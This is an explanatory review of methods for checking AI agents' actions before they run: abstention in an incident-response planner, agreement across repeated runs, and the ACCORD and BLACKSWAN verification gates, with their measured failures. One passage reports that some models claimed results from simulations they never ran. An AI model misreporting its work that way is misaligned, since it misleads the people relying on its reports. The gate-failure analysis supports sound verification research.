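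An earlier planner by the same team helps separate the effect of abstention from everything else. In Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, the model also proposed three actions and predicted the recovery time after each, but the planner always took the action with the shortest predicted time. The planner also retrieved current threat information. The table combines results from both papers.

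| System | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| 2026 planner, with abstention and feedback | 12.02 |
| 2025 planner | 13.46 |
| 2025 planner without retrieval | 14.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| o3 | 17.28 |
| 2025 planner without lookahead | 20.87 |
| 2025 planner without fine-tuning | 25.68 |

In 2025, the team counted an action twice if it included unnecessary steps. The figure for Gemini is the same in both papers, so the 2026 results probably follow the same rule. The 12.02 figure is therefore better read as a score than as a number of actions.

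Much of the planner's lead over Gemini predates abstention. The 2025 planner was 2.75 ahead, and the 2026 planner added 1.44. The gain from abstention and feedback would be 2.66 if measured against the version without retrieval.

Fine-tuning made the largest difference. The team had trained the small model on 68,000 incidents paired with response plans and reasoning. Without that training, the 2025 planner did far worse than every baseline, even with retrieval and lookahead. The baselines had no such training and got no help during the task, while the 2026 planner received a written explanation of why an action was effective or ineffective each time it abstained. Such an explanation is probably more useful than a digital twin, which would show only what happened. The comparison shows that a specialised small model with feedback can beat general models without it, but not that the gate would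 improve a stronger model. The three baselines date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Running a current model with and without the gate would be a better test, since Hammar and colleagues write that any language model can replace theirs.

The score also leaves out the time lost by abstaining. It counts only actions, so a round of feedback does not add to it. In a ransomware attack, the team points out, a delay of a few minutes in containing the malware can let it encrypt systems or spread.

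### Predictions from the same model

The same model proposes the actions and predicts their results, so a systematic error can pass the gate. If the model misreads a log and wrongly concludes that a vulnerability is present, for example, it may propose three ways of patching it and predict the same saving for each. The planner also stops when the model judges the task complete, so an error about the state of the network can end the recovery too early. How closely agreement tracks correctness also varies between tasks.

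In the 2025 paper, Hammar and colleagues worked out how accurate the predictions would have to be. They proved that lookahead avoids a hallucinated action, provided at least one candidate is sound, if

δ > 2ηJ(J̃ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time that a useful action brings, J is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and J̃ is the longest that the model predicts. The prediction error η is the worst-case sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state. The proof also assumes enough simulated recoveries to average out chance. If a useful action saves one step and recovery takes at most six, η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012.

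Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, fine-tuned the same type of 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples for a related planner. The model predicted the next state of the recovery exactly in 98% of held-out cases. If each action has only one possible result, 98% accuracy corresponds to an η of 0.04, more than three times the limit. The held-out cases came from the same dataset as the training examples, and a new kind of attack would presumably be harder to predict. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lookahead can still help when the condition fails. Hammar and colleagues call the filtering "inherently imperfect". In their experiment, the rate of hallucinated actions fell roughly linearly as they added candidates, not exponentially as the theory predicted. They took this as a sign that the conditions did not fully hold.

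Gao and colleagues' planner also predicts which security alerts should follow an action and compares them with the alerts that arrive from the network. If the two differ significantly, it revises its assumption about the attacker's tactics and plans again. This check can catch an error that all the candidates share, because it does not depend on them disagreeing. The check contributed only modestly to the results, possibly because most of the plans had about five actions. The planner took an average of 20 minutes to produce a plan of that length, mostly because of the simulated recoveries.

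### The convergence proof

Abstaining is useful only if feedback eventually leads to an action that passes the gate. Hammar and colleagues prove that it does, under two assumptions. The proof concerns regret, the total number of steps lost over K rounds of feedback compared with proposing the best action every time. If A is the number of possible actions and C is a constant, the regret is at most

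C√(A K ln K).

This grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. They conclude from this that every candidate will eventually be the best action, so the candidates will agree.

The first assumption is that the model behaves as an ideal Bayesian learner and chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses actions this way, has a known regret bound, which the proof applies to the model. The second assumption is that feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of how much time an action saves, although the feedback in the experiments was text.

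Even if both assumptions held, the bound would be loose for the first few rounds. With C = 1 and ten possible actions, the values the team used for its plot, the bound allows an average loss of 1.2 steps per round after 20 rounds, while a useful action may save only about one step. In the experiments, the regret levelled off after eight rounds, far sooner than the bound requires.

Hammar and colleagues support the Bayesian view partly by citing *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), but that paper reports evidence against it. A Bayesian learner's prediction should not change, on average, after it adds data it generated itself, because such data contain no new information. Falck and colleagues found violations of this rule in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang,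 2025) reports that models' updates resemble Bayesian ones but systematically give too little weight to older evidence. In the planner, feedback from early rounds could therefore gradually lose its influence.

Newer models that reason before answering do better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented proteins to classify and all the probabilities they needed. Without reasoning, the models' answers soon diverged from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, they were nearly exact as long as a formula could solve the problem. The models recognised that a harder version required simulation, but they couldn't run one, and some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it came close to the correct answer. The incident planner's model does reason, but its lookahead also relies on simulated outcomes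 that no program computes.

The proof also needs the model to choose actions in proportion to the right probabilities, which it may not do even if it can state them. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether small transformers choose this way when trained specifically to make decisions from examples in their input. The models chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. They consistently failed the statistical tests for Thompson sampling, for instance by changing their choices when the same evidence arrived in a different order. Yet some of them collected almost as much reward as Thompson sampling. The planner may likewise find good actions without meeting the proof's assumption, but the evidence for that comes from the levelling-off in the team's experiments, not from the theorem.

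## How well agreement predicts a correct action

MAKER and the incident planner both use agreement between samples as a sign that an action is right. In 2026, several researchers tested this assumption by running the same agent on each task many times. When the runs agreed, the agent was usually more likely to be right. But the link is fairly weak, and it weakens further as models become more repetitive.

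### Error rate and coverage

A task's agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. A gate can accept the task if this score reaches a set threshold and abstain otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of tasks the gate accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among accepted tasks. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*.

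Suppose an agent runs ten tasks five times each, and its most common answer is wrong on four of them.

| Threshold | Tasks accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the agreement threshold lowers the risk from about 40% to 20%, so agreement carries some information about whether an action is correct. But no threshold can remove the task on which all five runs gave the same wrong answer.

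### Repeated runs of one agent

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* measured this trade-off for an agent that could search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. Each question required facts from two documents. The table shows the error rate for a single run and for questions on which three or five runs all agreed, with coverage in brackets.

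| Model | Single run | All 3 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 12.8% (54%) | 11.3% (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 12.2% (62%) | 11.6% (55%) |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 11.9% (55%) | 9.8% (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 26.6% (65%) | 25.7% (58%) |

For three of the models, requiring three matching answers cut the error rate by between a third and a half, but the models abstained on about four tasks in ten. The requirement hardly helped Gemini. Judging by its figures, three runs gave the same wrong answer on about 17% of all tasks, compared with about 7% for the other models. For Gemini, agreement between sequences of actions was a better predictor. It was right on 86.5% of tasks when its ten runs used at most two different sequences, and on 41.2% when they used four or more. It seems to have often reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of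 actions.

Agreement helps partly because it separates easy questions from hard ones. After a correction for difficulty, the link between varied actions and errors became weak for Llama and GPT-5 and disappeared for Claude, so agreement would probably help less among tasks of similar difficulty. Three runs are also a small sample. A model that gives its most common answer only 60% of the time will still give it three times in a row in 22% of cases.

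An agent that writes to a database produces tool calls as well as answers, and a gate could check whether repeated runs agree on the tools or on their arguments. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated email, calendar and other tools. Where the runs used similar sequences of tools, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequences varied more. Agreement on the arguments did not predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. That is reasonable for the wording of a search or an email, but not for an order number. If every run looks up the customer and then issues a refund, the runs agree perfectly on tools even if they refund the wrong order.

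In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared how well several signals predicted whether a model had succeeded at a task. They used 478 tasks, most of them in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Each of five models ran a task once at temperature 0, which was the run being predicted, and then three more times with random sampling.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
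|---|---|---|
| Runs take similar actions | 3 runs | 0.705 |
| Model assesses its own run | 1 call | 0.691 |
| A judge model finds the same outcome | 3 runs, 3 calls | 0.686 |
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 |
| Final messages do not contradict each other | 3 runs, 6 checks by a small model | 0.603 |

These averages use the best version of each signal for each model and dataset, so a developer who had to choose one version in advance would do worse. Self-assessment predicted correct actions almost as well as agreement on actions did, using a fraction of the compute.

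Higher agreement can predict failure. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and the judge's agreement score on those tasks had an AUROC of 0.342, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. When an agent usually fails, two runs with the same outcome have usually both failed.

Bouchard and Chauhan calculated these scores after the runs finished, but a gate needs a score before the write happens. They also kept the history fixed and resampled only the next action, which is closer to what a gate could do. In that test, with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, no score exceeded 0.588.

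### When every sample is the same

In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) sampled five tool calls for each problem in xLAM, a function-calling dataset. With two models from a widely used closed family, all five calls matched on about 95% of the problems. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62.

A score that varies so little cannot do much better. Suppose 30 calls in 100 are wrong and the samples disagree on only five calls, all of them wrong. The agreement score then ranks those five below every correct call but ties the other 25 wrong calls with the 70 correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.58. A gate that required unanimity would accept 25 of the 30 wrong calls, a false acceptance rate of 83%. Across five models, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between the share of unanimous samples and the AUROC of agreement.

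A second model, Qwen3-32B, gave a better signal. The system runs the same request, tool definitions and proposed call through this model and records the probability of each token in the argument values, so the model does not need to generate anything. On the problems where all samples agreed, these probabilities still gave an AUROC of 0.72.

Some values are probable whatever the user asked for, so another version of the score subtracts the log-probability of the value when the request is hidden:

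log P(value | request and context) − log P(value | context alone).

A default quantity of 1 might have a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.85 without it, for a score of 0.06. An order number quoted in the request might have a probability of 0.5 with the request and 0.001 without it, for a score of 6.2.

The second model gets only the information the agent had, so it cannot supply a missing fact. Raw probabilities can also mislead when the correct value is unusual rather than a common default. In some settings, wrong calls had higher probabilities than correct ones, and the researchers needed labelled examples to tell whether a higher score indicated a correct call or a wrong one.

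Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, may explain some of the repetition, because it can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding (2026) suggests this explanation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* but does not test it. Ding drew 50 samples per question from three OpenAI models on question sets that included GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 had an agreement score of at least 0.8 on 77% of the GPQA questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that score on 62% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

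Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the answer options than on their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions. The original samples all used the same option order, so they could not reveal this effect.

Outside evidence can expose some unanimous errors. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight samples per question from a medical question-answering system. The unanimous answers were wrong in 100 of 746 cases on one exam-style benchmark and in 79% of cases on a set of expert-level questions. They then had the model write searches for evidence against its own answer, and sampled eight new answers with the retrieved documents in the prompt. Depending on the dataset, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones.

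Most wrong answers therefore survived the challenge. Wang and colleagues combined the challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The combined gate accepted about 55% of the unanimous answers on the exam-style benchmark, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

A gate that abstains only has to recognise a doubtful answer, but a system that resamples also has to find a better one. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, writes the change in accuracy from replacing answers as

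P(wrong answer replaced by a right one) − P(right answer replaced by a wrong one).

A score that perfectly separates wrong answers from right ones has an AUROC of 1, but replacing the wrong answers does not change accuracy if every replacement is also wrong. An average can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on 198 hard science problems from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its chance of success on 56.6% of them.

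Sethi tested action replacement on a 3-billion-parameter model playing a text-based game about finding and moving objects in a house. At each decision, the system reworded the prompt three times and replaced the proposed action if fewer than half of the new answers matched it. The match rate predicted success almost perfectly (AUROC 0.990). Yet the system solved the same 11 of 30 tasks as the plain model while making more than four times as many model calls.

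In a larger experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 56 of 60 school mathematics problems on the first try, and the gate never replaced an answer. Even correcting all four errors would not have produced a significant result, because the statistical test needed at least six changes in the same direction. Sethi describes the method as untested on these problems, not refuted. Strong models will often make too few errors on a small benchmark to show whether a gate helps.

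High uncertainty also does not always mean that more sampling will help. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the same uncertainty signal could predict in one environment that trying out possible continuations would help, and in another that it would hurt.

Voting on complete runs is an especially weak way to correct errors, because early errors affect the rest of each run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, increasing the number of runs from three to ten brought Llama's gain from voting to 4.4 percentage points, but Gemini's accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the tasks. Its accuracy was 71.7% on those tasks and 85.8% on tasks where the runs diverged later.

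The tools in that study could only read data. If an agent can also write data, an early error changes what the agent observes in later steps. Suppose a support agent refunds the wrong order. When it checks the records, it finds a completed refund, so the mistake looks like progress. A second run on the same database would start from the altered records, so it would not be an independent sample. To keep the runs independent, a developer would have to give each one its own copy of the database.

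Voting before each action avoids some of this. In the house game, DeepSeek solved 52 of 60 tasks with one sample per decision. It solved 56 when the system drew two samples per decision, and up to two more if the first two disagreed, but this took 2.2 times as many calls.

### Groups that agree on a wrong answer

Adding different models to a vote helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much evidence as

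n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each. With a correlation of 0.21, its ten votes were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so three votes were worth 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

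Independent votes are of limited use if they come from much weaker judges. Combining six frontier models with five small open ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for using agreement between independently trained models as a measure of confidence, but it too treats uncorrelated errors as the condition that decides whether this works.

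Letting models see one another's answers can make their agreement less reliable. Hu, in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), had groups of small models answer multiple-choice questions, then revise their answers after seeing those of the rest of the group. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups ended with the correct answer in 71% to 100% of cases when they started mostly right, but in at most 32% when they started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 did not help, and a correct minority lost at least 71% of the time.

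A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocked only harmful revisions would have to identify which original answers were right. The best signals Hu found for this had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89. Changing what a model saw before revising helped more. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one.

### When agreement is still useful

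Agreement requires no training, labelled answers or access to a model's internal probabilities. It also works reasonably well when samples still vary. On the more variable models tested by Zhao and colleagues, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model's scores were not clearly better. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agreement predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 compared with 0.48 to 0.55. Three runs cost $0.03 to $0.15 per question, which is little if a wrong action would be expensive.

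Agreement can also save money when a system already samples repeatedly. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once enough samples agreed. The rule used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

A developer still needs labelled tasks to measure the error rate at a given threshold, but can check without labels whether the samples vary enough to be useful. The developer can run a few hundred typical tasks several times each and count how often all the proposed actions for a task match. If they match on 95% of tasks, a gate based on disagreement can stop at most 5% of the actions, however many are wrong.

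## Testing a proposed change against the environment: ACCORD and BLACKSWAN

A gate can check a proposed refund by looking up the order, whereas ten samples can agree on the refund even if none of them is based on the order record. Two systems from 2026 make such checks before every write, using read-only queries. ACCORD, published in June by a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, looks for the facts that an action depends on. BLACKSWAN, published later that year by a group at Pohang University of Science and Technology, looks for facts that would show the action to be wrong. Both work with existing models and need no training.

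### Facts never fetched and facts overlooked

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shopping agent. The user asks it to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order straight away, the user pays for those as well. Rereading the request would not reveal the extra items, so the agent has to call the function that shows the cart, filter the contents against the checklist and order only what matches.

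Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a write can lack support. In an *incomplete* failure, the agent never fetched a fact the action needed. In an *overlooked* failure, the fact was already in the history, but the action contradicted it. To find out how common these are, the team sampled 30 failed runs on each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, shopping and payments, and ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. On both, GPT-5-mini ran in ReAct, a plain loop that alternates reasoning with actions and executes each action immediately.

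| Cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Information never fetched | 11 | 8 |
| Information overlooked | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 classified the AppWorld failures, and a script classified the ALFWorld ones. The script counts almost any failure as overlooking if it happens after the agent has seen the objects it needs. For example, it counts a run in which the agent picks up the right apple but runs out of steps on the way to the desk. Some of those 20 failures were probably due to poor planning.

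The incomplete failures often began with an assumption. An agent would write code to process a note without opening it to check its format. Another agent had to delete a payment card from several apps, but deleted it from one and never checked whether the others stored it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts mainly when they appeared many steps earlier or in a long response full of irrelevant fields.

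### A second agent that checks each write

ACCORD first works out which functions are writes. In AppWorld, each function's technical description shows whether it changes anything. Where no such description exists, a model sorts the functions once, before any tasks begin.

When the main agent proposes a write, ACCORD pauses it and passes the code, the history and the task to a second agent, the grounding agent, which quotes each constraint in the task and looks for evidence that the action meets it. The grounding agent first searches the history for facts the main agent overlooked, then queries the environment for whatever is still missing. It also checks ambiguous names, such as which of two Johns the user meant, and assumptions about the environment, such as that the cart is empty. Then it approves or rejects the action.

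When the grounding agent rejects an action, ACCORD removes the attempt from the history and adds the grounding agent's note. The main agent then proposes a new action. The note may contain only observations or queries for the main agent to make, not opinions. This should keep the grounding agent's mistakes out of the main agent's reasoning, although the grounding agent still decides whether an action runs.

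The gate is lenient in two cases where a stricter one would abstain. The grounding agent's prompt includes the instruction to "default to APPROVE" if the agent cannot tell whether an action is correct. Once the agent has rejected a set number of actions in a task, later writes run even if it rejects them.

In the ALFWorld version, the grounding agent writes a report on the state of the house before every action, and the main agent chooses its action again after reading the report. The grounding agent gives no verdict and cannot block an action, so this version is not a gate.

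ACCORD also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt to explore the environment before acting and to inspect a record's contents before using them. The next table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that each model solved. The benchmark has a normal set of 168 tasks and a harder set of 417, and a task counts as solved only if all of its tests pass.

| Model | Normal, ReAct | Normal, ACCORD | Harder, ReAct | Harder, ACCORD |
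|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

Most of the largest gain came from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of ACCORD separately on GPT-5-mini.

| Set-up | Normal | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| With a prompt to survey the environment first | 61.9% | – |
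| With a prompt to inspect contents | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| With both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| With both prompts and the grounding agent | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the two prompts account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained. The grounding agent added the other 2.2 points, or about nine tasks out of 417. It added more on the normal tasks, 6.0 points, or about ten tasks out of 168. The results on the harder tasks support the simple conclusion that an agent does much better if its prompt tells it to read before it writes. Jiang and colleagues instead take the last row as evidence that checking each write just before it runs matters most.

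The prompt to survey the environment did not help by itself. Jiang and colleagues think the agent collected facts before it knew which action would need them, and that many later steps then buried the relevant ones.

### Self-critique without new evidence

A simpler alternative to querying the environment is to have the model criticise its own action. Jiang and colleagues adapted Self-Refine so that GPT-5-mini reviewed and revised each proposed write before it ran, but made no queries. The share of tasks solved fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the normal AppWorld tasks, from 42.0% to 40.1% on the harder ones, and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. Each drop amounts to six to nine tasks, so none is strong evidence alone, but the share fell in all three cases. In the AppWorld runs, the team often saw the model assume something false about the environment and then confidently reject an action because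 of it.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of related methods, explains that internal feedback cannot identify what is missing when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. For example, if the model has no information about what is in the cart, further reasoning won't supply it.

Self-critique can work when the model has all the information it needs to check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Such values are hard to find but easy to check against the formula, which is in the prompt. Having the models review their answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge, up to 13.25% of answers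 went from right to wrong, though most models still improved slightly overall.

An agent's action can involve both kinds of error. In an example from ACCORD's prompt, a user wants to split a $120 dinner bill equally with three friends, and the agent is about to send $50. The model can work out from the request alone that each share should be $30, but not whether all three friends came to the dinner.

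### Looking for evidence against an action

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar dinner to explain BLACKSWAN. An agent has to split the bill among the people who attended. It confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, then charges someone who had cancelled by message. Every check passes, but the agent never asks what could make the guest list wrong.

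The name BLACKSWAN comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute its theories. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. The system likewise tries to refute a proposed write and lets it run if the attempt fails. The agent's own model carries out all three steps of the attempt.

1. The model states what it expects the action to accomplish. The statement covers this action only, so that unfinished parts of the task do not count against it.
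2. The model lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong. It has to do this before making any new queries.
3. The model tests the suspicions with up to 50 read-only queries and gives a verdict on each one.

For the second step, the harness lists every function call in the proposed code with all its parameters, including those the agent left at their defaults. The prompt covers five kinds of fault. The action might affect the wrong object, cover only some of the objects it should, or use a wrong value. Something already in the environment might change its effect, or the action might not account for some of the words in the task. Each suspicion must be tied to a specific part of the code or task, which discourages vague ones.

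One confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the model drafts a replacement using the evidence it has found. Some suspicions depend on what happens when the action runs, such as whether a network connection will fail. The model can defer these, and they don't block the action. Like ACCORD, BLACKSWAN stops blocking after a limit. It allows three new drafts per step and runs the last one even if a suspicion remains. An ambiguous request can raise the same suspicion in draft after draft. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent should then ask the user, but BLACKSWAN doesn't yet do this.

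One of their worked examples shows how the two systems differ. The user has alarms for work meetings and wants to disable the ones for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. Three coworkers have cancelled. Under both systems, the agent searches for "cancel meeting", finds two emails and proposes to delete an alarm. Both gates block the deletion because the user asked to disable the alarms, not delete them. With ACCORD, the agent then disables two alarms and tries to finish. The grounding agent searches for "cancel" to check for missed cancellations, finds no others that concern a work meeting, and approves. With BLACKSWAN, the model raises the possibility that someone cancelled in different words. It searches for phrases such as "cannot make" and finds an email titled "Skip this time?", so the agent disables the third alarm too.

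ACCORD's last check gathered outside evidence, but its query assumed what the check was meant to test. Sampling a model three times has much the same weakness when all three samples share a misreading.

Language models seem to favour this kind of query. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested them on a classic psychology task. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule. It proposes other triples, learns whether each one fits, and tries to guess the rule. If the model guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, it gets a yes whether the rule is that or just "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would tell the two apart. In all eleven set-ups tested, models proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that did not.

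Prompts that pushed the models towards counterexamples or opposites raised the share of rules they found from 42% to 56% on average. This matches the results for the six set-ups in which models reasoned before answering. In the five set-ups without reasoning, one prompt raised the share from about 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%. A prompt to look for counterexamples may therefore be of little help to a model that cannot work out what a counterexample would be.

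A test chosen to fit a guess can also refute it. If a model guesses "even numbers" and the rule is "even numbers below ten", trying 20, 22, 24 exposes the error. In the alarm example, both gates caught the deletion just by comparing the action with the request. Checks of what an action requires are useful, but they tend to miss errors in how the agent understood the task.

### Fixing the suspicions before looking

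Oh and colleagues varied two features of BLACKSWAN to see which one mattered. The first was whether the model looked for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions the action had to meet. The second was whether the model wrote these down before making any queries or formed them as it went along. The table shows the share of harder AppWorld tasks that Qwen3.5-27B solved with its reasoning mode off.

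| The model looks for | Written down first | Formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action must meet | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults added 5.6 points when the model had to write down its suspicions before testing, but made almost no difference (0.1 points) when it formed them while testing. Writing the list first added 8.9 points for faults and 3.4 for conditions. The smaller differences could partly be chance, since the full system's score in this setting had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs.

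Oh and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise ones it can easily dismiss. It can also drop or reword a concern that turns out to be hard to dismiss. A fixed list prevents this because the model has to give a verdict on every item.

They compare this to preregistration, where scientists commit to a hypothesis before collecting data, and cite *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) for the principle. That paper presents POPPER, a system in which agents test scientific claims by running a series of experiments. When there is no effect, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but an agent that looks at the data first and then picks the most striking of 20 independent tests will find one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

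POPPER avoids this by choosing each test before looking at the data the test will use. It converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, whatever the earlier tests showed. It multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α (20 for α = 5%). The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most α.

BLACKSWAN uses the same order of steps but doesn't provide the same guarantee. It calculates no error rate, and nothing ensures that the list of suspicions includes the right one. It also guards against a different bias. A scientist who looks at the data first may find an effect that doesn't exist, while an agent that looks first may miss a real fault.

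### Comparing the two systems

With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B solved 84.7% of the harder AppWorld tasks under BLACKSWAN. Jiang and colleagues had reported 69.8% for ACCORD with the same model. They had not released their code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from the description and got 63.5%.

That figure comes from a prompt with one worked example, and all the systems in the main comparison received one. When Oh and colleagues gave their version of ACCORD three examples, it solved 71.9%, slightly more than Jiang and colleagues had reported. The reimplementation therefore seems sound, and the fairest estimate of BLACKSWAN's lead is probably about 13 points rather than 21.

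The difference between confirming and refuting explains only part of BLACKSWAN's lead over ACCORD. BLACKSWAN also makes the agent read a function's documentation before calling it and match the words of the task to functions. Even the weakest version in the two-by-two comparison solved 72.6% of tasks without reasoning, compared with 69.3% for ACCORD with three examples.

BLACKSWAN is much stricter than ACCORD. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Many of the actions BLACKSWAN rejected may have been harmless, since the agent solved more than half of the tasks without any checks. In the alarm example, BLACKSWAN blocked the first draft partly on the suspicion that the code handled only one of two alarms, but the agent might have handled the other in its next step. BLACKSWAN also searched more widely. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failed tasks, none of the checking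 queries reached the app where the error was, compared with 11.3% for BLACKSWAN.

The extra work is expensive. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B on the harder tasks with one worked example. All tokens are priced at the same rate.

| System | Solved, with reasoning | Cost per task | Solved, without reasoning | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4% | $0.047 | 48.0% | $0.044 |
| ACCORD, reimplemented | 63.5% | $0.130 | 55.0% | $0.112 |
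| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | $0.447 | 81.5% | $0.366 |

With reasoning on, BLACKSWAN costs 9.4 times as much as the plain agent but solves 26 more tasks in every hundred, so each additional solved task costs about $1.50. ACCORD costs less than BLACKSWAN but solves fewer additional tasks, at about $1.60 each. Turning on the model's reasoning helped much less than adding BLACKSWAN's checks. BLACKSWAN solved more tasks without reasoning than any other system did with it.

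ACCORD's benefit also varied more between models. On the harder tasks, a reimplementation of ACCORD raised MiniMax M2.7's score from 53.0% to 63.1% but lowered that of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 12.2% to 8.6%. GLM-5.3-Flash went from 77.5% to 76.7%, a difference of about three tasks. BLACKSWAN raised all three models' scores, to 73.9%, 27.6% and 83.5% respectively. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

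On WebShop, a simulated online store, BLACKSWAN raised the share of successful purchases from 38.1% to 50.8%. The prompts for this test included some help with the store, such as the information that every task had been written for a product in the catalogue, which gave the model a reason not to give up when a search found nothing.

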